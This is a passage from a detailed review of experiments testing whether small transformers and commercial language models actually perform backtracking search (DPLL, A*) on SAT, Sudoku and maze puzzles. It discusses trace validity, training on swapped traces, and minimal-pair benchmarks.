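When the history was removed, the ordinary model's score fell, although the state block still contained everything relevant, while the masked model's score rose. Phua and colleagues attribute the masked model's low score with full histories to token positions beyond those in training, and about 70% of these runs ended when they reached the token limit. Other ways of reducing the influence of history, such as randomly deleting earlier blocks during training or keeping only the last three, left the solve rate below 5% in the state-only test. Training on single states worked as well as the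 mask did, so the difficulty lies in learning from full records rather than in making the decision.

With the usual history available, however, the masked model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at judging when to backtrack. It ranked 90% of mixed pairs correctly, against 94% for the ordinary model, and wrongly favoured backtracking in 9% of sound states, against 3%. History was evidently useful as long as the test histories resembled the training ones. The mask also helps only if each block states the whole situation. When Phua and colleagues removed the variables' values from the blocks, the masked model solved about 5% of the puzzles, while the ordinary model, which could use information from further back, solved 18%.

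### The solver behind the model

The models reached these solve rates with help from an external solver. The models chose which variable to guess, which value to try and when to backtrack. The solver did all the unit propagation, exposed the contradictions, undid the failed guesses and wrote out the new state after every step. Without the solver, none of the models solved more than a negligible share of the puzzles.

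The remaining decisions did not require a neural network either. Simple programs that chose guesses by fixed rules and used the same solver solved every test puzzle. A program that guessed at random also solved all the 50-variable formulas, although the quality of the guesses began to matter under a tight budget. Phua and colleagues therefore present their puzzles as a diagnostic. The experiment is good evidence about what a transformer learns from long records, but poor evidence that it can search alone.

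They also measured which mistakes do the most damage. Suppose the path to a solution has M points at which the model could wrongly retreat, and it does so with probability α at each. The model then completes the path with probability $(1-\alpha)^M$, which is only 12% for α = 0.1 and M = 20. Phua and colleagues took a perfect dead-end detector and deliberately added errors to its output. When it wrongly flagged 10% of the states that could still lead to a solution, the search still solved 89% of the puzzles, because many formulas have more than one path to a solution. At 30%, it solved 17%. When the detector instead missed half of the dead ends, the search solved every puzzle, because it reached the contradictions later.

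Backtracking too late wastes time, but abandoning a branch too early can discard the only solution, as happened in the flawed narration once the puzzle had a seventh clause. A model that backtracks often may therefore be searching badly, even if it looks careful.

### Deducing and guessing in Sudoku

In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with 42 million parameters on Sudoku. The model has no solver, so it has to make the deductions itself. Each move is a single token such as 472, which puts a 2 into row 4, column 7.

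The training records alternate between deduction and guessing. The model first fills every cell that has only one possible digit and places every digit that has only one possible cell in a row, column or box. Both rules are unit propagation applied to the nine-literal clauses of the Sudoku encoding. When neither rule applies, the model writes a token saying so, then the number of open guesses, then a guess. If a cell later has no possible digit, the model writes a "dead end" token and tries another digit in the cell where it last guessed.

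Several deductions are often available at once, but a solver's record shows only one of them as the next step. Giannoulis and colleagues therefore trained the model to give probability to every legal deduction, using the sum of −log p over all of them as the loss. The model learned the rules much faster this way than when only the recorded move counted as correct.

The model trained by Giannoulis and colleagues solved 98.9% of 100,000 random Sudokus. Shah and colleagues had earlier trained the same architecture on seven human solving strategies, without any guessing, and their model solved 67% of a comparable collection. The seven strategies can solve only about 63% of the puzzles in that collection, so a model that never guesses is unlikely to solve many more. Guessing and recovering from wrong guesses evidently made more puzzles solvable. Giannoulis and colleagues also reached 99% on a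 variant of SAT in which exactly one of the three literals in each clause must be true.

These accuracies measure only the final solutions. The last digit the model wrote in each Sudoku cell counts as its answer, so a run that backtracked illegally could still count as a success. Every test Sudoku also has exactly one solution, so the model never has to show that a puzzle has none. These results are therefore less informative about systematic search than those of Pan and colleagues, whose models had to distinguish solvable from unsolvable formulas.

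### Fewer guesses and less search

Giannoulis and colleagues then trained a model to need as few guesses as possible. They allowed it a single guess at a time. If the basic rules didn't complete the grid from there, the process restarted at the guess with no memory of earlier attempts. With this simpler procedure, the model solved 99.8% of random Sudokus, more than the model that backtracked through several levels of guesses.

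Guessing works because nearly every random Sudoku has at least one cell whose digit unlocks the rest. If the model gives such cells a total probability of P, it needs 1/P attempts on average, and Giannoulis and colleagues trained the model to minimise this number. The usual training objective would also penalise the model for neglecting any of the useful guesses, although one reliable guess is enough. The median was 1.5 guesses with their objective and 2.2 with the usual one. A hypothetical player who knows the whole solution, but not which cells unlock it, would have a median of 2.3.

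Blind guessing could not be this accurate. Before each guess, the network processes 81 additional positions, one for each cell, and training pushes each of them towards the correct digit. The guess can therefore draw on a draft of the entire solution, although the record of moves contains only the guess. Much of the work happens before the model makes a move. Because the restarts have no memory, the procedure never rules anything out, so it isn't a systematic search, even though it solves more puzzles than a systematic search does.

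### Teaching pretrained models to go back

The experiments described so far used small transformers trained only on puzzles. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, started with pretrained language models, the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They first trained a model on correct solutions, then let it continue from partial solutions while a checking program marked its failures. Each failed branch became a training example whose correct response is a command to return to a particular earlier step. When the trained model issues such a command, a program deletes everything after that step and inserts a short note about what went wrong.

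The largest gain came on a maze-like task in which the model is given only the exits from its current location, and a wrong turn may not lead to a visible dead end until several moves later. The model trained on failures solved 76.5% of these mazes, compared with 3.8% for a model trained only on correct solutions.

Beresnev and colleagues also graded the backtracks, counting one as perfect if it returned to the last correct step before the first mistake. On the maze task, 47.7% of backtracks were perfect, compared with 14.4% in Blocksworld, where the model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks.

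A backtrack can be imperfect and still be legal. DPLL returns to the latest guess with an untried alternative, which may lie deep inside a branch that an earlier mistake has already made unsolvable. Going straight to the original mistake requires knowing where it was. But backtracking too far discards good work, and leaving a sound branch may discard the solution, so the low Blocksworld figure is still evidence against a disciplined search.

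Backtracking also explains only part of the improvement. In Blocksworld, training on failures raised the solve rate from 29% to 50%, and a quarter of all tasks were solved only by the model trained this way. But it backtracked in only about 11% of those tasks. In the rest it went straight to the goal, which suggests that the training mainly taught it to choose better forward steps. On small Sudokus, tripling the training on failed branches improved the backtracks but usually lowered the solve rate of models that had learned by repeated exploration.

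### Explanations that lowered the score

The Sudokus in that experiment had four rows and four columns, and the model rewrote the complete grid at every step. In another version, it also had to explain each digit in words. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Training | Mixed, grids only | Mixed, with explanations | Hard, grids only | Hard, with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
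| Correct solutions only | 65% | 31% | 48% | 20% |
| Solutions and failed branches | 82% | 58% | 66% | 34% |

Training on failures helped in every column, but adding explanations lowered scores by 24 to 34 percentage points. A larger Qwen model wrote the example explanations. It was shown the grid before and after each move and instructed to explain why the new digit was the only valid option. The checking program verified the grids but not the explanations, so some explanations may have justified moves that weren't forced.

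This result doesn't show that written reasoning is harmful in general. The grid already records the state of the search, so the model didn't need the explanations as working memory, and it had to learn to produce them from the same 1,200 puzzles. The small grid is also a limitation, because only 288 completed 4×4 Sudokus exist and 1,200 training puzzles could easily cover nearly all of them.

### Two backtracks in forty puzzles

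In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) tried to transfer backtracking to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by distillation, or training it on text from a stronger model. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve SAT puzzles while marking each conflict and repairing it. They kept 496 of 500 records after checking that the final assignments were correct, but didn't check the steps in between. They also trained a control model on the same records with the conflicts and repairs cut out.

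On 40 new puzzles, the model trained on repairs twice wrote a conflict marker followed by a revision, and the control model never did. This is very little evidence, because if two such responses were distributed at random among the 80, both would come from the first model about one time in four. The comparison also favors the model trained on repairs, because only responses with a marker count, and Dixit and colleagues had removed that marker from the control model's training text.

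The example response in the paper casts further doubt on the repairs. In it, the model sets x₃ to false because constraint 1 requires it, finds that constraint 2 fails, and changes x₃ to true. This change resembles backtracking but is invalid, because constraint 1 forced x₃ to be false and left no alternative to try. Since no other variable had been assigned, the correct conclusion was that the two constraints contradict each other.

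### From small models to general ones

Pan and colleagues' results answer a question their theorem left open, by showing that ordinary next-token training can find weights that let a model write long, legal DPLL runs. These weights also work on kinds of formulas absent from training. The Sudoku results show that a model can learn backtracking together with the deductions it depends on. But training has not reliably produced a procedure that works on problems of any size, even where suitable weights exist.

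General language models are trained very differently from the small transformers, which learned only from solver records. Those training sets ranged from 5,000 records to millions and used compact notations designed for the purpose. A general model learns mostly from human prose, which seldom includes abandoned attempts, and later from rewards that often depend only on the final answer. Nothing in that training requires its written steps to follow DPLL or any other fixed procedure. The pretrained Qwen models are closer to general models, and they backtracked in a much less orderly way than the transformers trained only on SAT.

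The failures don't necessarily carry over to commercial models either. A commercial model may have 100,000 times as many parameters as the ones Phua and colleagues tested, and much more varied training. It also rarely restates the whole position at each step, so it needs its earlier text to work out the current position. Dependence on history is a fault only when the text contains a complete and current summary and older steps still influence the model. Phua and colleagues suggest clearing a language model's context after each step and supplying only such a summary, but they haven't tried it.

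Giannoulis and colleagues compared their Sudoku model with general models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, none of which solved any puzzles. But they told the models not to use backtracking, and they tested the reasoning models on only ten puzzles in each format. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether those models could search, and it provides no evidence about their successors.

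A small model that improves after training on search records may also have learned from the content of the steps or just benefited from extra tokens and computation before the answer. Beresnev and colleagues and Dixit and colleagues removed the failed branches from the records for their control models, but this doesn't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires training on records whose steps are wrong.

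## Models trained on wrong or irrelevant search records

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same mazes and correct paths. Some models also saw a correct record of a search through each maze, while others saw a record of a search through a different maze. If search records help only because the model learns to carry out the search in text, records from the wrong maze should be useless.

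### Replaying a search through a maze

Each maze is a 30×30 grid in which some cells are walls, and the model has to write a path from a start cell to a goal cell. The training records come from a path-finding algorithm called A*. It keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest sum of steps from the start and estimated steps to the goal. It moves each explored cell to a closed list, adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list, and stops when it explores the goal.

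A line such as "create 3 4 c2 c5" adds cell (3,4) to the open list and records that it is two steps from the start and an estimated five from the goal. A line that begins with "close" explores a cell. The validator replays a model's trace line by line and rejects it at the first illegal move, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace if the final path differs from the one found in the trace. It doesn't check that the model always explores the most promising cell, so a valid trace is a legal search of the maze but may not follow A* exactly.

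The mazes used here are an imperfect substitute for logic puzzles. A* compares many partial paths instead of making guesses and undoing them after a contradiction. It also has at most 900 cells to explore, while the number of possible assignments in a SAT puzzle doubles with every variable. Every maze has a path, so the models never have to show that there is no solution. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), which studies a different type of network on mazes and Sudoku, suggests that mazes may be intrinsically easier.

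### Traces from the wrong maze

The models were transformers with about 380 million parameters, trained from random weights on 500,000 mazes. One group learned from Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and another from the cave-like mazes used for an earlier model called Searchformer. For the swapped version, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the A* traces among the mazes. They tested each model on five types of maze, of which Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while Drunkard and Searchformer mazes can have them. These are the shares of mazes solved:

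| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

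The models trained on swapped traces wrote a well-formed search of some other maze, then the correct path through the one they had been given, so none of their traces were valid. On most types of maze they did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces. A second pair of Searchformer models with different starting weights showed the same pattern.

Swapped traces could help in two ways. Each extra token gives the network another pass to work on the real maze, regardless of the token's content. The traces also give the network thousands of additional training tokens about coordinates and neighbouring cells, which may teach it how grids work. The comparison with the no-trace model doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

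For models trained on correct traces, trace validity and correct answers were quite strongly linked on familiar mazes. When the Wilson model found a correct path through a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 98% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues treat anything below 100% as evidence that validity doesn't reliably predict correctness, which is a demanding standard for traces with hundreds of steps.

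Their test on harder mazes is more informative. They trained a model on mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 88% of the correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 52% did, and the share of mazes solved fell from 68% to 16%. But a trace of that length has about 850 steps, so one illegal step in 1,300 would be enough to lower the share of valid traces to 52%.

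Another kind of error gives more direct evidence about whether the model's answer depends causally on its search. In 8% of the Wilson model's responses across the five types of maze, the trace was a legal search that reached the goal, but the model then wrote a different path. In those cases, at least, the model didn't simply copy its answer from the search.

### What the swap does and doesn't establish

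For these mazes, training on irrelevant steps worked about as well as training on relevant ones. So if a model gets better at a task after training on search records, that doesn't by itself show that it uses the content of the steps.

The models trained on correct traces may still have used their own traces. Two networks can reach 80% by different methods, and the one trained on swapped traces had to learn a method that didn't rely on the text. Showing that the other network doesn't rely on it either would require editing its traces and checking whether its answers change.

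The advantage of swapped traces may even be a sign that the other models did depend on theirs. Among the models trained on Searchformer mazes, 31% of the correct-trace model's traces were malformed, compared with 4% of the swapped-trace model's. A malformed trace will often ruin the answer if the model takes its path from the trace, but not if it finds the path some other way.

### Rewarding only the final path

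Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces. This is how the models did on the type of maze they had trained on:

| Model | Mazes solved, before → after | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
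| Searchformer, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but validity hardly changed in one of the correct-trace models and fell by almost half in the other. Newly solved mazes with flawed traces don't fully explain that fall, because the share of the Searchformer model's traces with no errors also fell, from 39.7% to 32.8% across all five types of maze.

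This is to be expected, because the reward doesn't penalize illegal steps that leave the path correct. But the Wilson model's traces stayed valid under the same kind of reward, so rewarding only answers doesn't always make traces less valid.

### Does a longer trace mean a harder puzzle?

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that the length of a model's reasoning measures its effort. They used a model trained on correct traces of Wilson mazes and measured difficulty by the number of operations A* needs. When they gave the model 100 grids with no walls, where it only had to walk from start to goal, it solved five. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

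On real mazes, the results depended on whether the model had been trained on that type of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues report that the rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of the A* trace was 0.98 on new Wilson mazes, a familiar type, and 0.02 on Searchformer mazes, an unfamiliar one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two lengths put the mazes in the same order.

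Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a puzzle is to the training data, and that the correlation on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall. The first conclusion fits the data well, but the second is harder to establish. The Wilson mazes in the test were new, and a model that had learned to imitate A* on that type of maze would produce the same correlation. The model solved none of the Searchformer mazes, so all the traces there come from failed searches. A long trace can therefore mean that the model is failing, which is a good reason not to treat length as a measure of effort on unfamiliar puzzles.

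### The argument against calling it reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University ran both maze studies, draws a broader conclusion from them. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop describing a model's intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They argue that the text needn't have the same meaning for the model as for a reader. When the two meanings agree, the reason may be that the training data contained similar text, not that the network performs the steps described.

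Besides the mazes, they rely on experiments with pretrained Llama and Qwen models that answer questions, in which training on incorrect intermediate steps with correct answers gave better results than training on correct steps. They also cite DeepSeek's R1. An earlier version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and retraining it to write readable English lowered its accuracy.

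In a study with human participants, Kambhampati and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it than when they saw the answer alone. The researchers would base trust on checking the solution rather than on the reasoning. They suggest thinking of the intermediate text as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory.

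One argument by Kambhampati and colleagues goes too far. DeepSeek had drawn attention to R1 writing "aha" in the middle of a solution, as if it had had an insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the model has no internal state that could change at that moment, and that the next pass differs from the previous one only by one extra token. But the network that Pan and colleagues built by hand to run DPLL also keeps no state outside its text, and the single token "backtrack" still determines what it does next. Experiments are needed to find out whether "aha" has any such effect in R1.

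The same network shows that intermediate text can mean what it appears to mean. This is consistent with the position paper, which concedes that such text can have an interpretable meaning and argues only that nobody should assume it does.

### Pretrained models

The most common objection is that small networks trained from scratch on mazes are a poor guide to large language models. According to Quanta Magazine, every researcher interviewed for its essay agreed that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed such critiques more bluntly, but he was calling an Apple team's results wrong, not those of the maze studies.

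Valmeekam and colleagues tested the objection by training Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, since training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training on paths alone raised accuracy to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing, whereas they had added more than 70 percentage points to the small model's accuracy.

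Correct traces helped on depth-first mazes. The model solved 99% of them after training on correct traces, compared with 78% after training on no traces and 77% after training on swapped ones. Whenever the model trained on correct traces found a correct path, its trace was also valid. On Drunkard mazes, the model trained without traces did best, solving 62%, compared with 53% for correct traces and 38% for swapped ones. So in the one pretrained model tested on mazes, the content of the traces affected accuracy, but training on correct traces did not always help.

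A pretrained model may also recover from training on bad records. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, planted errors in worked solutions to school maths problems and trained a one-billion-parameter model on them. Its accuracy was 44% after training on clean solutions and 14% when every solution was corrupted. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because two thirds of the corrupted sets also taught wrong final answers. Reinforcement learning on correct answers then raised accuracy to about 60%, almost regardless of how corrupted the solutions had been.

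Reinforcement learning reached only 35% without worked examples beforehand, but 69% after eight three-line examples with false sums. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples teach the layout of a solution and that reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. If so, we can't tell from wrong steps in the training records whether the finished model's steps are wrong or don't contribute to its answer.

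### Problems that need more steps

Another reply comes partly from Kambhampati's own group. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swap with computer-generated maths problems in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, so that a program can check every step. They trained small transformers from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 (beyond training) |
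| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A program that always answers zero would score about 15%, so the swapped-trace model had learned almost nothing useful about the long problems. It did well overall because most problems in the first column are short. Even in that column it did worse than the model with no traces, so the advantage that irrelevant text gave the small maze models doesn't hold in general.

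Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much work must be done in sequence. An unfamiliar type of maze changes the layout of a grid of fixed size, while a longer maths problem adds steps that depend on earlier ones. This agrees with the theory of what written tokens add. Tokens that contain nothing about the current problem let the network do more operations in parallel, but they don't allow a longer sequence of operations because they can't carry results from one pass to the next.

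Traces still don't have to be valid to be useful. Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the tokens in the first tenth of each training trace. The resulting model was as accurate as the one trained on clean traces, although none of its own traces passed the checker. The scrambled part still contained the right names and values, and the rest of the trace was intact. Heavier scrambling lowered accuracy. On problems with 20 operations, accuracy fell to 44% when the first three tenths of each trace were scrambled, and to 18% when the first half was scrambled, about the same as with no trace.

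### Evidence from Sudoku

For logic puzzles, the closest experiment is by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. They trained pretrained models on Sudoku records from a depth-first solver, with a fixed number of wrong turns and backtracks in each record, and then applied reinforcement learning. All the records ended in the correct solution. These are the shares of puzzles solved:

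| Backtracks per record | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

Reinforcement learning without such records made no progress on Sudoku. The content of the records therefore affected the result, and records with five backtracks worked better than records with none for all three models. But records with more backtracks are also longer, and the smallest Qwen model's two scores of zero suggest training was unstable. Cai and colleagues found that records with the right format but the wrong content can still help later reinforcement learning, which agrees with the maths results of Misra and colleagues.

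A model can also produce both valid traces and correct answers in Sudoku. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a transformer that chooses the order of its layers as it runs. It was trained on correct records of five solving strategies, and on puzzles that each of the five can solve, nearly all its traces were valid and its answers correct. The DPLL-trained models of Pan and colleagues did almost as well on SAT formulas of the sizes seen in training.

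Neither experiment included swapped records. The results on maths problems suggest that a model trained on traces from other formulas would fail on large formulas, where unit propagation can take many dependent steps. Such a model might do as well as such models did on mazes if the formulas had only a handful of variables, because a network can check every assignment in one pass.

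## Accuracy on easy, hard and minimally changed puzzles

Only the companies that build commercial language models can retrain them on swapped records, as researchers did with the maze models, but anyone can choose which puzzles to test them on. Two methods may give the same answer on most puzzles and different answers on a few, and a model's accuracy on those few is evidence about which method it uses.

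A model that carries out DPLL in its text should get a puzzle right if the run is short enough to finish and the model makes no mistakes. A model that relies on a statistical shortcut, such as "many clauses, so no solution", should do well on typical random formulas and badly on exceptions, even those that take only a short search. A model that proposes assignments and checks them should do well when a puzzle has many solutions.

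All these methods should do worse near the threshold ratio of 4.27 clauses per variable, where solutions are scarce, DPLL runs are long and the number of clauses doesn't help predict whether a formula has a solution. A drop in accuracy there is therefore weak evidence against search. Exceptional formulas, and formulas with unusually many or few solutions, are more informative.

### Random formulas with up to ten variables

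Hazra and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas, some written as lists of clauses and some as the food-ordering puzzles described earlier. The models had to give a satisfying assignment or declare that none exists. All of them were most accurate on the easy formulas, far from the threshold. Near the threshold, accuracy fell to about 10% for every model except R1, which was more accurate there than the others were on the easy formulas.

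Misreading the puzzles is an unlikely explanation for the low scores. When Hazra and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo only to translate the food puzzles into clauses and passed the result to a conventional solver, accuracy was close to 100% at every ratio. Near the threshold, putting three solved examples in the prompt didn't raise accuracy.

Formulas with more clauses have fewer solutions, which helps explain the drop. A formula with ten variables and 20 clauses has about 71 solutions on average among its 1,024 assignments, so someone who tries 20 assignments at random will usually find one. With 43 clauses the average is about three solutions, and 20 random tries succeed around 6% of the time. Guessing and checking without any search could therefore produce high accuracy on formulas with few clauses and roughly 10% near the threshold.

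Hazra and colleagues found that every model except R1 was more accurate on solvable formulas when a larger share of the assignments were solutions, as we would expect if the models were guessing. This held both near the threshold and away from it. R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share, which suggests that it was doing something other than guessing. R1's higher scores are weaker evidence of this. The result also fits the signs of backtracking that they saw in R1's text.

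R1 also reached nearly perfect accuracy on two easier kinds of formula: Horn formulas, which unit propagation alone can solve, and 2-SAT formulas, which have two literals per clause and which fast algorithms can solve. On 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, R1 often recognised that a formula was solvable when asked only for a verdict, but often failed to find a solution when it had to give one. Some of its correct verdicts may therefore not have come from finding a solution.

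The formulas are small, which limits what these results can show. On average, it takes about eight clause checks to find one that a random assignment violates, so trying all 1,024 assignments takes roughly 8,000 checks, and a DPLL run is far shorter. R1's accuracy is therefore compatible with DPLL, a less orderly enumeration, or a parallel check that a network could do in a single pass. The results don't show how R1 would perform on a search too large for enumeration or a single-pass check.

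### A correct answer after giving up

The appendix of Hazra and colleagues' paper includes an answer that deserves no credit for search. Given a formula with ten variables and 49 clauses, the model mentions DPLL, sets variable 7 to true, writes that solving the puzzle by hand would be impractical, and returns the empty answer that means "no solution".

That answer is correct. Suppose variable 4 is true. The clauses (7∨9∨¬4) and (¬4∨7∨¬9) then require 7 to be true, whatever 9 is. With 4 and 7 true, (¬4∨10∨¬7) makes 10 true and (¬7∨2∨¬4) makes 2 true, so (¬10∨¬4∨¬2) fails.

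Now suppose 4 is false. If 3 were true, (¬3∨8∨4) and (¬3∨9∨4) would require 8 and 9 to be true, which violates (¬9∨4∨¬8), so 3 must be false. Then 10 must be false by (4∨¬10∨3), and 1 must be false by (3∨¬1∨10), so (1∨3∨10) is false.

The full proof uses only 11 of the 49 clauses, and the model wrote none of it. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate long, complicated formulas with unsolvability.

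### Puzzles that differ by one edit

A stricter test compares two almost identical puzzles with opposite answers. For example, the earlier six-clause formula with (a∨b) added as a seventh clause has only one solution, in which b is true and the other three variables are false. Changing clause 5 from (a∨b∨d) to (a∨¬b∨d) leaves no solution. Setting a to true fails as before. If a is false, the seventh clause forces b to be true, the new clause 5 forces d, clause 6 forces c, and clause 4 fails.

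The two formulas have the same numbers of variables and clauses, so a rule based only on those numbers must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Pan and colleagues used pairs like this to train and test small transformers. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, used them to test commercial models. They started with unsolvable formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, a range in which most random formulas are solvable. They made each one solvable by flipping the sign of a literal, replacing a literal or deleting a clause, and confirmed the results with a solver.

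Small edits can also expose memorised answers. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "at least one of Ben and me is a knave", Ann must be a knight and Ben a knave. If she says "both of us are knaves", Ann must be a knave and Ben a knight. A model that repeats the first answer will get the second puzzle wrong. Verbatim recall is less of a concern with random formulas. Hazra and colleagues generated their own and hadn't published them before the test, although they suspect that all the models had seen other SAT problems in training.

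### What a biased model scores

Zhang and colleagues measure the Accurate Differentiation Rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model correctly judges both the solvable formula and the unsolvable one.

They used 70 pairs for each number of variables. A model that always answers "solvable" gets 70 of the 140 formulas right, so its accuracy is 50%, but it gets no pair right and its differentiation rate is 0%. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, is a respectable-looking 0.67 if "solvable" counts as the positive answer. On ordinary random formulas, its accuracy depends entirely on the ratio of clauses to variables. All the random 75-variable formulas that Zhang and colleagues generated at a ratio of 3.5 were solvable, and none of those at 5.5 were. The table gives the scores of some simple strategies:

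| Strategy | Accuracy at ratio 3.5 | Accuracy at ratio 5.5 | Accuracy on pairs | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer "solvable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answer "solvable" if the ratio is below 4.27 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each formula | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Solve every formula correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second strategy looks perfect on random formulas but fails on every pair. The coin-tossing strategy gets a quarter of the pairs right, so a low but positive differentiation rate isn't evidence of ability. A model that is right on 90% of the solvable formulas and 60% of the unsolvable ones has an accuracy of 75%. Its differentiation rate is between 50% and 60%, and is 54% if its errors on the two halves of a pair are independent.

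Comparing the differentiation rate with the rate that independent errors would produce is often more useful than looking at the rate alone. If a model gives similar formulas the same verdict because they look alike, its rate will be lower than independent errors would produce. In one trial, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether graphs can be coloured so that no two connected points share a colour. Its accuracy was 77% and its differentiation rate was 60%, about what independent errors would have produced. The pairs in that trial therefore added almost no information beyond the accuracy on each kind of graph, although Zhang and colleagues took the result as a sign that ordinary measures overstate reasoning ability.

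### Results on the pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, though not all of them at every size. With five or ten variables, differentiation rates were close to 100%. With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right, while the models not designed for long reasoning typically got less than 20%. All the models except GPT-5 had an accuracy of about 50% at this size, the same as tossing a coin or always giving the same answer.

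GPT-5's rate was 35% with 50 variables, but about 80% of its runs timed out. The rate almost certainly covers only completed runs, in which case it comes from at most 14 pairs, of which the model got about five right. Random guessing would get five or more right about a quarter of the time. The timeouts are good evidence that GPT-5 usually could not finish in the time allowed, but too few pairs were completed to give a reliable measure of its accuracy when it did finish.

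In a separate test on the unsolvable formulas alone, reasoning models such as GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoner recognised more of them than the other models did, but all the models got worse as formulas grew. Some non-reasoning models failed on almost all the larger formulas because they kept answering "solvable".

This gap between reasoning and other models may partly reflect the prompt. It specified a step-by-step method but limited the output to the verdict, the numbers of branches and conflicts, and a solution if there was one, with "no extra explanation". Reasoning models can work at length before their visible answer, but the other models may have followed this instruction and written hardly any working. Their scores may therefore not show what they could do if allowed to write more.

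Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 distinguished nearly all the 2-SAT pairs, even with 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 got almost no pairs right beyond ten variables. Solving a 2-SAT formula can take a long chain of deductions, but it never requires a search through exponentially many cases. GPT-5's results therefore suggest that keeping track of 50 variables was not its main difficulty on 3-SAT, although 3-SAT formulas near their threshold also have about four times as many clauses as 2-SAT formulas near theirs.

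### The same formulas as graphs and boxes

Researchers can turn any 3-SAT formula into a different kind of problem without changing the answer. One such problem is vertex cover, which involves choosing at most k points of a graph so that every line has at least one chosen end. The textbook translation gives each variable two connected points, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a triangle with a corner for each literal, and a line connects each corner to the matching point. For n variables and m clauses, a cover of n + 2m points exists exactly when the formula is solvable.

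Zhang and colleagues translated their pairs into vertex cover problems and three-dimensional packing puzzles. A solver that works with the logical structure should give the same verdict in every version. Across all models, the verdict on the formula matched the verdict on the vertex cover problem in 75.3% of cases and the verdict on the packing puzzle in 80.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models use stable decision rules across representations.

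A simple bias could produce the same agreement. A model that ignores the puzzle and answers "solvable" 90% of the time will give the same verdict on both versions of a puzzle in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Since many of the tested models favoured "solvable", the agreement isn't evidence that they recognised a common structure.

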